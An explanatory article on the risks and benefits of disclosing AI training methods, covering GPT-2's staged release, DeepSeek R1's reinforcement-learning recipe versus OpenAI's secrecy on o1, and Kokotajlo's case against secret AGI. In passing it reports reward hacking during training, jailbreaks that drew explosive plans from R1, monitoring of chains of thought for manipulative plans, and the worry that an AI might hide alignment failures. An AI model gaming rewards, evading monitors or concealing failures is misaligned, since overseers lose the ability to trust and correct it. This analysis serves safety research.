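# Disclosing new AI training methods: benefits for safety research and the spread of capabilities

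## What is disclosed, to whom, and how to weigh it

When a company finds a new way to train advanced AI systems that makes them more capable than earlier ones or makes them work differently, it has to decide how much to disclose. The argument for publishing is that safety researchers outside the company can study a new kind of system much better if they know how it was trained. These are alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, and evaluators, who test systems for dangerous abilities. The argument against publishing is that the same description helps other developers build such systems, and some of those developers will be careless or hostile.

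Disclosing a training method can both help safety research and spread capabilities, so the two effects have to be weighed for each method. Companies also have a commercial reason not to disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science with over 100 contributors, accepts that developers sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but adds that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers to study the models.

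### What a training method is

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a network of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, which determine what text the model produces in reply to a given text. Developers train the model by adjusting these weights in two stages. In pretraining, they run immense quantities of text through the network until the model predicts well what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model more useful. In part, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. It also goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards outputs that succeed and penalises those that fail. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check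 that the answer is right.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely in this way, to work through a problem at length before it answers. The text it writes while doing so is its chain of thought. Such models need more computing power in training and in use, and they do much better in mathematics, coding and science. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models larger. This shift makes secrecy matter more, because a company can try to hide a post-training procedure, while the idea of making models larger is already widely known.

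A training method is a general way of producing a capable model, such as large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, rather than any one model produced that way. A recipe describes the method in enough detail for a competent team to repeat it. Disclosure is anything that makes all or part of a method known outside the developer, whether to everyone or to selected people.

### Publishing a method, releasing weights, giving access

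People often run these three acts together under the word "open", and they have different consequences.

Readers of a published method still need chips, data and staff to use it, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download, run, inspect and retrain the model without understanding how the developer made it. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer doesn't release the training code and data. A company shares less when it only lets users send requests to a model through an app or programming interface. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can filter requests, keep records of them and cut users off. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes)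 through such an interface.

A company can do any of these without the others, or combine them, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it published both the weights of its reasoning model R1 and an account of its training. Even when a model's weights and training method are both secret, its abilities can still spread, mainly through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because it needs an existing teacher.

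Model weights can't be fully withdrawn once they are public. Hosting sites can take down a file, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. A training recipe is even harder to withdraw because there is no file to delete.

### Degrees and audiences

Disclosure of a method comes in steps. The announcement of GPT-2, a language model that drew wide attention for its fluent text, shows a company stopping at different steps for different parts of its work. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the world some things and held back others:

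| What a developer can disclose | What an outsider gains | What OpenAI did in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| That the method exists | A reason to look for it | Announced the model and how it works in outline |
| Results | The size of the gain, and on which tasks | Published benchmark scores |
| Sample outputs | A glimpse of behaviour, through the developer's selection | Published samples, some of which it chose by hand |
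| The recipe | The means to repeat the work, given chips and data | Published a technical paper |
| Code and data | A shortcut past much of the reconstruction | Withheld the training code and the dataset, released code for sampling text |
| Weights | The system itself | Withheld the full model, released a much smaller one |

The order of these steps is approximate, since a developer can skip one by releasing weights while saying little about the recipe. Even the early steps have both risks and benefits. For example, a rival who learns only that a method works can stop wondering whether to spend money on it.

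A developer can choose whom to tell separately from what to disclose. It can inform everyone, or only paying customers, partners under contract, auditors or a government testing body. It can also tell a small group first and a larger one later. Whether it can inform safety researchers without informing everyone is a separate and difficult practical question.

### The GPT-2 experiment

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and OpenAI had trained it on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The company said it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. It called the partial disclosure "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and conceded in the same announcement that some researchers could reproduce the work.

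MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI moved only in May 2019 from withholding the full model to what it called a staged release. That month OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters, about a quarter of the full size, and gave the two largest versions to partners in AI and security research. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. In its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it staged the release because time between releases lets people analyse risks and benefits as the models grow.

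OpenAI and its partners studied GPT-2 before the full model's release, and OpenAI reported the findings in its post on the final release. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could fine-tune the models to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company judged too low for use on its own. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

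OpenAI drew criticism from both sides of the disclosure question. In February, EFF, the American digital-rights organisation, objected to the manner of the release and saw a risk in hinting at dangers without backing up the claim. Others thought the delay achieved nothing. Before OpenAI had reached the last stage of its release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. Some groups did follow OpenAI's lead for a while. According to OpenAI's August 2019 timeline, Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar model, had held back their own large models.

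The absence of visible misuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that misuse went unseen. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. More importantly, OpenAI withheld weights, code and data but published the method. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model that OpenAI had already described, which is why two students could rebuild it. The episode is therefore some evidence of how long a developer can hold back a model when the method is public, but very little evidence of what happens when the method is secret.

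Staging also requires the developer to keep control of the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service in 2022, and that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

The GPT-2 dispute prompted the most careful attempt to say when publication helps and when it hurts. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noticed that both OpenAI and its critics were borrowing from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the vendor and then tell the public. Gokaslan, for instance, pointed out that the delay between the two steps is often only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the conditions that make such openness sensible for software also hold for AI. They considered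 only whether disclosing a piece of research, on balance, promotes or reduces deliberate misuse, leaving out economic benefits, scientific progress and effects such as military instability.

The first factor on the attackers' side is counterfactual possession, which means getting the knowledge even without the disclosure. An attacker might discover it independently, learn it from another attacker or read it in someone else's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to leave that last route out of the decision. If every group publishes because it expects another to do so soon, all of them publish, so each should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule of conduct, but it is a misleading way to forecast what one company's silence will achieve, because a company that decides alone does not control the field. If a rival's paper is a month away, staying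 silent keeps the knowledge from attackers for only that month.

The second factor is the capacity of potential attackers to absorb and apply the research. This depends on whether they will read and understand the work, whether they would need a large investment and further know-how to use it, and whether knowledge meant for defence can also serve an attack, as when attackers can learn from a detector's design how to evade it. For training methods, the need for investment seems to matter most, since a recipe for reinforcement learning is of little use without a good pretrained model and the chips to train it further.

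Defenders face the same two tests. If they would have had the insight anyway, or already knew of the danger, publication gives them little. Three more factors then decide whether they can turn knowledge into protection:

- Resources for finding solutions: how many more people or organisations will work on the problem because of the disclosure.
- Availability of solutions: whether the weakness sits in the fundamentals of a system or near its surface, whether defenders can detect an attack and whether detection is enough, and whether the attack is so powerful that it overwhelms any defence.
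- Cost of spreading a solution: whether one party can impose the fix centrally, as with a change to a website, or a large population must act, and how willing people are to adopt it.

The more severe the possible harm, the more strongly the result counts for or against disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend comparing the available forms of disclosure, since a paper without code helps different people than a paper with a ready-made tool.

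They argue that publication matters most to actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it, and they draw this as a curve. A simple way to put it in numbers is to take the probability that an actor can use the knowledge once it is public and subtract the probability that the actor would have found it alone. With invented figures, a leading laboratory might gain 0.1 (1.0 minus 0.9), a hobbyist 0.05 (0.05 minus 0), and a competent second-rank team, which falls in the zone, 0.7 (0.8 minus 0.1).

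Who gains from a disclosure depends on the kind of knowledge disclosed. If only a handful of the best scientists in the world could have had the idea, even very strong actors gain from reading it. If anyone can run what is disclosed, weaker actors gain too. A deep insight mainly helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker ones, and weights help those who cannot afford the training. A published training method therefore mainly helps developers who have money, chips and staff but lack the idea, and these are mostly not the people who gain from published weights.

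### Software, viruses, locks and bombs

These factors make software flaws an unusually favourable case for openness. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. People constantly find new flaws, which are easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find a given flaw on their own.

Other fields lack one or more of these conditions. Research on how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders if they can develop a treatment in reasonable time, but some viruses resist vaccination, and HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. They also give an example that involves no advanced technology. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to abandon master-key systems worldwide,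 lock by lock, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. Publishing work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without helping either to protect its own, because centrifuge designs are of no use in defending against a nuclear attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing AI research is less like disclosing software vulnerabilities than AI researchers tended to assume, mainly because AI misuse so often exploits ordinary social life. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detection has limits too. Grover's developers found that the generated articles that got past their detector were harder to detect, unless the detector could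 train on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also require monitoring telephone calls. Counterfactual possession, or whether people would gain the knowledge without publication, doesn't favour openness either. Some states could do the research themselves, but many other wrongdoers could not, while the likeliest defenders include companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and need the publication least.

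They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. The argument is sound for the harms it considers, but those are the ones people feared in 2019, mainly fake text and fake voices. When a model finds flaws in code, the remedy is a patch, as in computer security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI there.

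Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, later applied the same argument to releasing weights. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve. Users of an open-weight model can disable its safeguards and train new dangerous abilities into it, researchers need much time and money to find and fix its faults, and nobody can make users install the corrected version. The point about slow and costly fixes also applies to methods, but the point about safeguards applies only to weights, because a training method has no safeguards to remove.

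In an appendix directly relevant to training methods, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess the whole line of work a paper contributes to, not just the paper itself. For example, some critics had called GPT-2 harmless because its text was hard to steer, but follow-up models soon began to remove that limitation.

The other, Appendix B, extends the framework from malice to negligence, where the threat comes from people who use a technology carelessly or put its risks below their other goals. Shevlane and Dafoe mention laboratories with poor biosafety and the graduate student whose supposedly harmless computer worm spread out of control. The factors stay the same, but whereas defenders against a malicious user must protect the world around the technology, a defective technology can itself be repaired, either by the developer before publication or by other researchers afterwards. This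 greatly weakens the argument about unpatchable social habits, because a corrected training method can spread through the same papers as the faulty one. The correction will help only if careless developers adopt it, though, and they are the people most likely to skip one that is expensive or reduces performance.

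## What OpenAI withheld about o1 and what DeepSeek published about R1

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, but did not publish the method behind them. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper on how it trained the model. *Nature* published a longer, peer-reviewed version of the paper on 17 September 2025.

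| What a developer can disclose | OpenAI on o1 | DeepSeek on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Benchmark scores | Benchmark scores, including scores after each stage of training |
| Sample outputs | A few full chains of thought that OpenAI chose; summaries for users | Full chains of thought, for anyone who runs the model |
| The recipe | An outline in a few sentences | A paper, with many more settings in the *Nature* version |
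| Code and data | Neither | Code for running the model and samples of the data |
| Weights | None | R1, its forerunner R1-Zero and six smaller models |

### What OpenAI said about the method

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, contains little about training. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the process used data very efficiently. In training, the model learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. In the system card, which covers the model's safety testing, OpenAI (2024) also wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the o1 models to reason in a chain of thought.

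The announcement also included two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a US exam for top high-school math students. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and it also rose as the model took longer on each problem. OpenAI said that the limits on scaling up this approach differed substantially from those of pretraining, but did not explain what the new limits were.

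With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74.4% of the AIME questions, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, o1 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 50.6%. Most of the headline figures were for a model the public couldn't yet use. OpenAI had released only an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on the AIME. On the day of the launch, Willison (2024) pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the new models had major trade-offs in cost and performance.

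OpenAI did not name its algorithm in the announcement. It also left out how it scored the model's attempts, which problems it trained the model on, and how much computing power it used.

### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought, the text it wrote while working on a problem. Users saw a model-written summary instead, though the announcement included the raw chains of thought for a handful of difficult problems. OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, but it explained only the last at any length.

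OpenAI argued that if a chain of thought is legible and faithful, meaning that people can read it and that it reflects how the model really arrives at an answer, the company could search it for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the model can write freely. Training the chain of thought to comply with OpenAI's policies or to please users might teach the model to write harmless-looking text whatever it was about to do, so OpenAI decided not to do so. But without that training, a chain of thought may contain things a company doesn't want its customers to see, so OpenAI hid it.

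The argument supports hiding raw chains of thought from the general public, but not from researchers. It is also irrelevant to whether to publish the training method, a decision OpenAI did not discuss in the announcement. OpenAI didn't elaborate on competitive advantage either, but the hidden text has clear commercial value, since a rival with many thousands of o1's chains of thought could use them for distillation.

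OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's chain of thought had disadvantages. It tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer.

Some users tried to extract the hidden text, and OpenAI sent them warnings. PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes an email that told the recipient to stop and threatened loss of access to the model after further violations. One user said that including the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger the warning. 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models* reports that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla also received a warning and protested that he had been red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Landymore, writing for Futurism, also relied on users' social media posts and earlier reporting by Ars Technica.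 These accounts establish that OpenAI sent such emails, but not how many people received one or whether OpenAI banned anyone.

### The first imitations

Other developers were already trying to get similar results. According to DeepSeek's January paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), different researchers had tried rewarding models for each correct step instead of only for the final answer, using other forms of reinforcement learning, and borrowing search algorithms from game-playing programs. DeepSeek judged that none of this work had matched o1's general reasoning performance.

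One imitation came fairly close in mathematics before the end of 2024. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports that it scored 50.0% on AIME, above the 44.6% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, it scored 54.5%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%. Different companies ran these tests, so small differences mean little, but the gap in science is too wide to dismiss.

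### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek trained two large reasoning models. It built R1-Zero to find out how much reinforcement learning could achieve by itself, then used what it had learned to build R1 for ordinary users. Both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time.

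For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, because it suspected that human examples would restrict the model to human ways of solving problems. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version, describe a training loop that works as follows:

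1. The training program takes a question with a checkable answer and puts it into a fixed template. The template tells the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, between separate markers, and gives no advice on how to reason.
2. The model writes 16 different responses to the question, each of them up to 32,768 tokens long. DeepSeek doubled this limit late in the run.
3. A program scores every response. It awards an accuracy reward if the final answer matches the reference answer or, for programming problems, if the code passes a set of tests. It awards a separate format reward if the reasoning stands between the right markers. The two rewards carry equal weight.
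4. The program compares each response with the other responses to the same question, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so.

DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. Developers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. A fixed rule is harder to exploit, but it restricts training to problems with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably check them.

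The comparison in the fourth step is the core of an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers had published earlier. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, all in the right format, and two of them are correct. All eight earn the same format reward, so it cancels out and only accuracy matters. The accuracy rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

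If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success affects the model more than a common one. If all eight had been correct, or all wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing about accuracy from the group. The most useful questions are therefore those the model sometimes gets right.

The advantage applies to every token of a response, so a wrong turn in the middle of a successful chain of thought becomes more probable along with the rest. It takes many responses for training to separate the habits that lead to correct answers from those that don't. GRPO includes two safeguards against changing the model too abruptly. It limits how much an update can improve the training objective by making a response more or less probable than before, and it applies a small penalty as the model drifts from a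 recent copy of itself.

An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second "value" model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO replaces that estimate with the group average, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantages were lower resource use and convenience.

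Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The January paper gives 71.0% for the final score. Its responses also grew much longer. DeepSeek counted words that suggest the model is checking its work, such as "mistake", "however" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not written any of this into the template or the rewards.

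However, R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Training on checkable problems had also done little to improve its writing or general question answering.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek dealt with these problems by alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning.

In the first stage, which DeepSeek calls the cold start, it fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. Many came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept responses with correct answers and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style. It used a language model to rewrite more in the same style, then had people check the results. This editing gave R1's reasoning its friendly first-person tone. DeepSeek warned that the tone reflects its own design choices and could lead users to trust the model too much.

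The second stage repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This reward made the text more consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the model from the second stage to generate new training examples. The model answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and readable responses, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection, instead of continuing to train the second-stage model.

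The fourth stage was another round of reinforcement learning, this time on every kind of request. DeepSeek still used rules to score answers in mathematics, code and logic. For general requests it trained two reward models, one on 66,000 pairs of responses to judge helpfulness and the other on 106,000 labelled responses to judge safety. It used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

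Guo and colleagues published scores for the model after each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, % of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1, cold start | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2, reasoning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3, new examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
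| R1 after stage 4, all requests | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

The cold start made the model more pleasant to use but considerably worse at mathematics, and the later training stages reversed that decline. R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, so most of the extra work went into making a usable product.

In the fourth stage, the helpfulness reward model judged only the final part of the response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model judged the entire response, including the chain of thought. DeepSeek thus gave R1's reasoning the kind of training that OpenAI had said it must avoid if it wanted to monitor o1's.

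### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek also used the roughly 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It did not train these models with reinforcement learning, though it noted that doing so would have improved them further.

Even the smallest of the six models scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, although it was far weaker than GPT-4o on science questions. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5%, and the version with 32 billion scored 72.6%, above the 63.6% scored by OpenAI's o1-mini.

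DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without training on R1's outputs. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model scored 47.0%, about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview and 25 points below the distilled model of the same size. R1's outputs were therefore more useful to a developer with a modest base model than R1-Zero's training method.

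### The attempts that failed

DeepSeek's account of its failures would help another team avoid wasted work. DeepSeek had tried a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and telling whether a given step was right, and using the reward model led to reward hacking. DeepSeek concluded that the benefits were too small to justify the extra computation.

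DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. A language model has far more possible continuations to explore than a Go player has moves. When DeepSeek limited the search, the model tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The company also struggled to train a second model to guide the search well.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a third failure. DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, and their AIME scores barely improved. Only models with at least 32 billion parameters improved clearly. Size may not be the whole explanation, since the supplement also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after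 reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove that any of these approaches was a dead end.

### R1 and o1 on the same tests

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December 2024. As a record of where the two models stood in January 2025, the results were:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
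|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, mathematics (%) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (%) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in several languages (%) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

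R1 had caught up with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, the areas where a program can check the answer. The difference of 0.6 percentage points on the AIME is less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question paper. R1 was behind in science and far behind in factual recall, which reinforcement learning on reasoning problems does little to improve.

DeepSeek ran the tests on its own model but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had difficulty getting access to o1 from mainland China. It had removed from its training data passages that matched test questions, but it admitted that this method can't catch reworded questions. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, provided some independent support. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

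### What the training cost

The supplement to the *Nature* paper was the first place where DeepSeek put a price on the reasoning training. The company used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and it calculated the cost at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour:

| Work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
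| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, contrasted the $294,000 cost of R1's reasoning training with the tens of millions of dollars that competitors had reportedly spent. The contrast is misleading because the $294,000 covers only the last part of the work and excludes the base model, which CGTN said had cost roughly $6 million. The reasoning training accounts for less than 5% of the combined cost of about $6.3 million.

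The $294,000 also excludes much of the research. The table has no entry for DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which tested the approach on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, or for the failed attempts, the 32-billion-parameter comparison or the distilled models. The figure covers only chip time, not salaries, human annotation or the purchase of the 512 chips. It is a fair estimate of what repeating the final runs would cost someone who already had a comparable base model, the data and a working recipe.

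### The *Nature* version and the limits of DeepSeek's disclosure

The January paper explained the method well enough for a specialist to follow but omitted many practical details. Eight months later, Guo and colleagues published the learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps and dataset sizes, along with several of the prompts and a description of the training software. Such details can determine whether an attempt to repeat the work succeeds. For example, Guo and colleagues warned that one GRPO setting, the clip ratio, weakens the model if it is too low and can make training unstable if it is too high, and they gave the value they had used.

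DeepSeek also added a safety evaluation, which the January paper had lacked. It rated R1 by itself as moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o, and acknowledged that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, could get it to produce plans for making explosives. R1's reasoning ability could make such plans more workable. DeepSeek also noted that anyone with the weights could fine-tune the safeguards away. R1 was safer when combined with an external filter that uses a list of keywords to flag risky conversations and a second model to review them. The filter runs on DeepSeek's service and doesn't come with the weights, so DeepSeek recommends that people who download them build a similar one. By the time this evaluation appeared, CGTN was reporting more than 10.9 million downloads.

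*Nature* described R1 as the first major language model to go through formal peer review. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, called this a welcome precedent and said that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. Gibney reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that other researchers were by then trying to extend the methods beyond mathematics and coding.

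DeepSeek still withheld its full training datasets and the full code for training its models, though it released statistics and samples of the data and the code for running the models. It described V3-Base's pretraining data only in general terms, as web pages and e-books, which left room for a dispute over how much R1 had benefited from text written by OpenAI's models.

The published numbers are also incomplete. R1-Zero trained on 32 questions in each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in total. Guo and colleagues count this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. Their list of reasoning questions adds up to fewer than 90,000, so it probably doesn't cover everything R1-Zero trained on. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a later critical review of the study, criticizes the study for being opaque about its training data and hard to reproduce.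 Another team could follow DeepSeek's method with its own questions and software, but it could not repeat the original run exactly.

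## The argument that disclosure lets outside safety research keep pace

R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose full chain of thought outsiders could read. What they did with it is a good test of the argument for disclosing new training methods. That argument has five premises:

1. A new training method brings new failures, so safety results from older systems may not carry over.
2. Outsiders can't study these failures without the method, or at least a system made by it.
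3. Outsiders do work that the developer's own staff would not do.
4. Developers adopt what outsiders find.
5. The findings arrive while they can still make a difference.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. By AGI he meant a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he saw a good chance that somebody would train one before the end of the decade. He guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep the system secret for longer, even while using it to automate their own research.

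During those months, a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, where physicists had to calculate whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He expected equally grave arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

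He thought small numbers were especially dangerous because a system might try to hide some alignment failures. Developers can notice and repair most faults, but if a system is more capable than they are and has wide permissions, a single failure that it tries to hide could be catastrophic.

Kokotajlo had once believed the opposite, because he thought openness would cause an intense race and that the winner would be somebody who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. By 2025 he believed that the race was happening anyway and that rivals were already going about as fast as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about an American project whether or not the American public did, just as the Soviet Union had found out about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress. He admitted that he had treated publishing everything as the only alternative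 to secrecy, and that he had underestimated the danger that even well-meaning leaders of a secret project would be tempted to abuse their power.

He therefore proposed a compromise in which companies would publish their best internal benchmark scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. The public would know what the latest systems can do, and scientists could do alignment research on them, but terrorists would not get the weights. Scientists could also criticise a company's safety case, its written argument that the system is safe enough, and employees could do so in public without asking permission.

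Kokotajlo expected disclosure to bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to analysing safety cases, searching models for misalignment and making progress on technical alignment research. He conceded that it would let "various bad actors find out about various things sooner". He thought people exaggerate this downside, since the main foreign adversaries would learn most of the information by spying anyway and a safety case wouldn't help them go faster. He was not confident in the argument, and even less confident in the particular policies.

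Kokotajlo gave no calculation for the multiplier, but his proposals imply a number in that range, since 10,000 outside researchers would be 250 times as many people as 40 insiders. This comparison ignores how much computing power or inside knowledge each person has. The compromise also doesn't require companies to publish their training methods. Kokotajlo wanted them to disclose capabilities and safety arguments and to provide access to models. The training method would be relevant only where critics needed it to judge the safety case, as they probably would if the case rested on what training was supposed to have taught the system.

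### New methods and new failures

Reasoning training seems to change how safely models behave. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models that developers had made by reinforcement learning, distillation or fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The tests covered toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy, refusal of harmful requests and the handling of questions about recent events. Models made by each method got worse in at least one respect. On neutral prompts, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the ordinary models, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning caused the largest increase in stereotyping.

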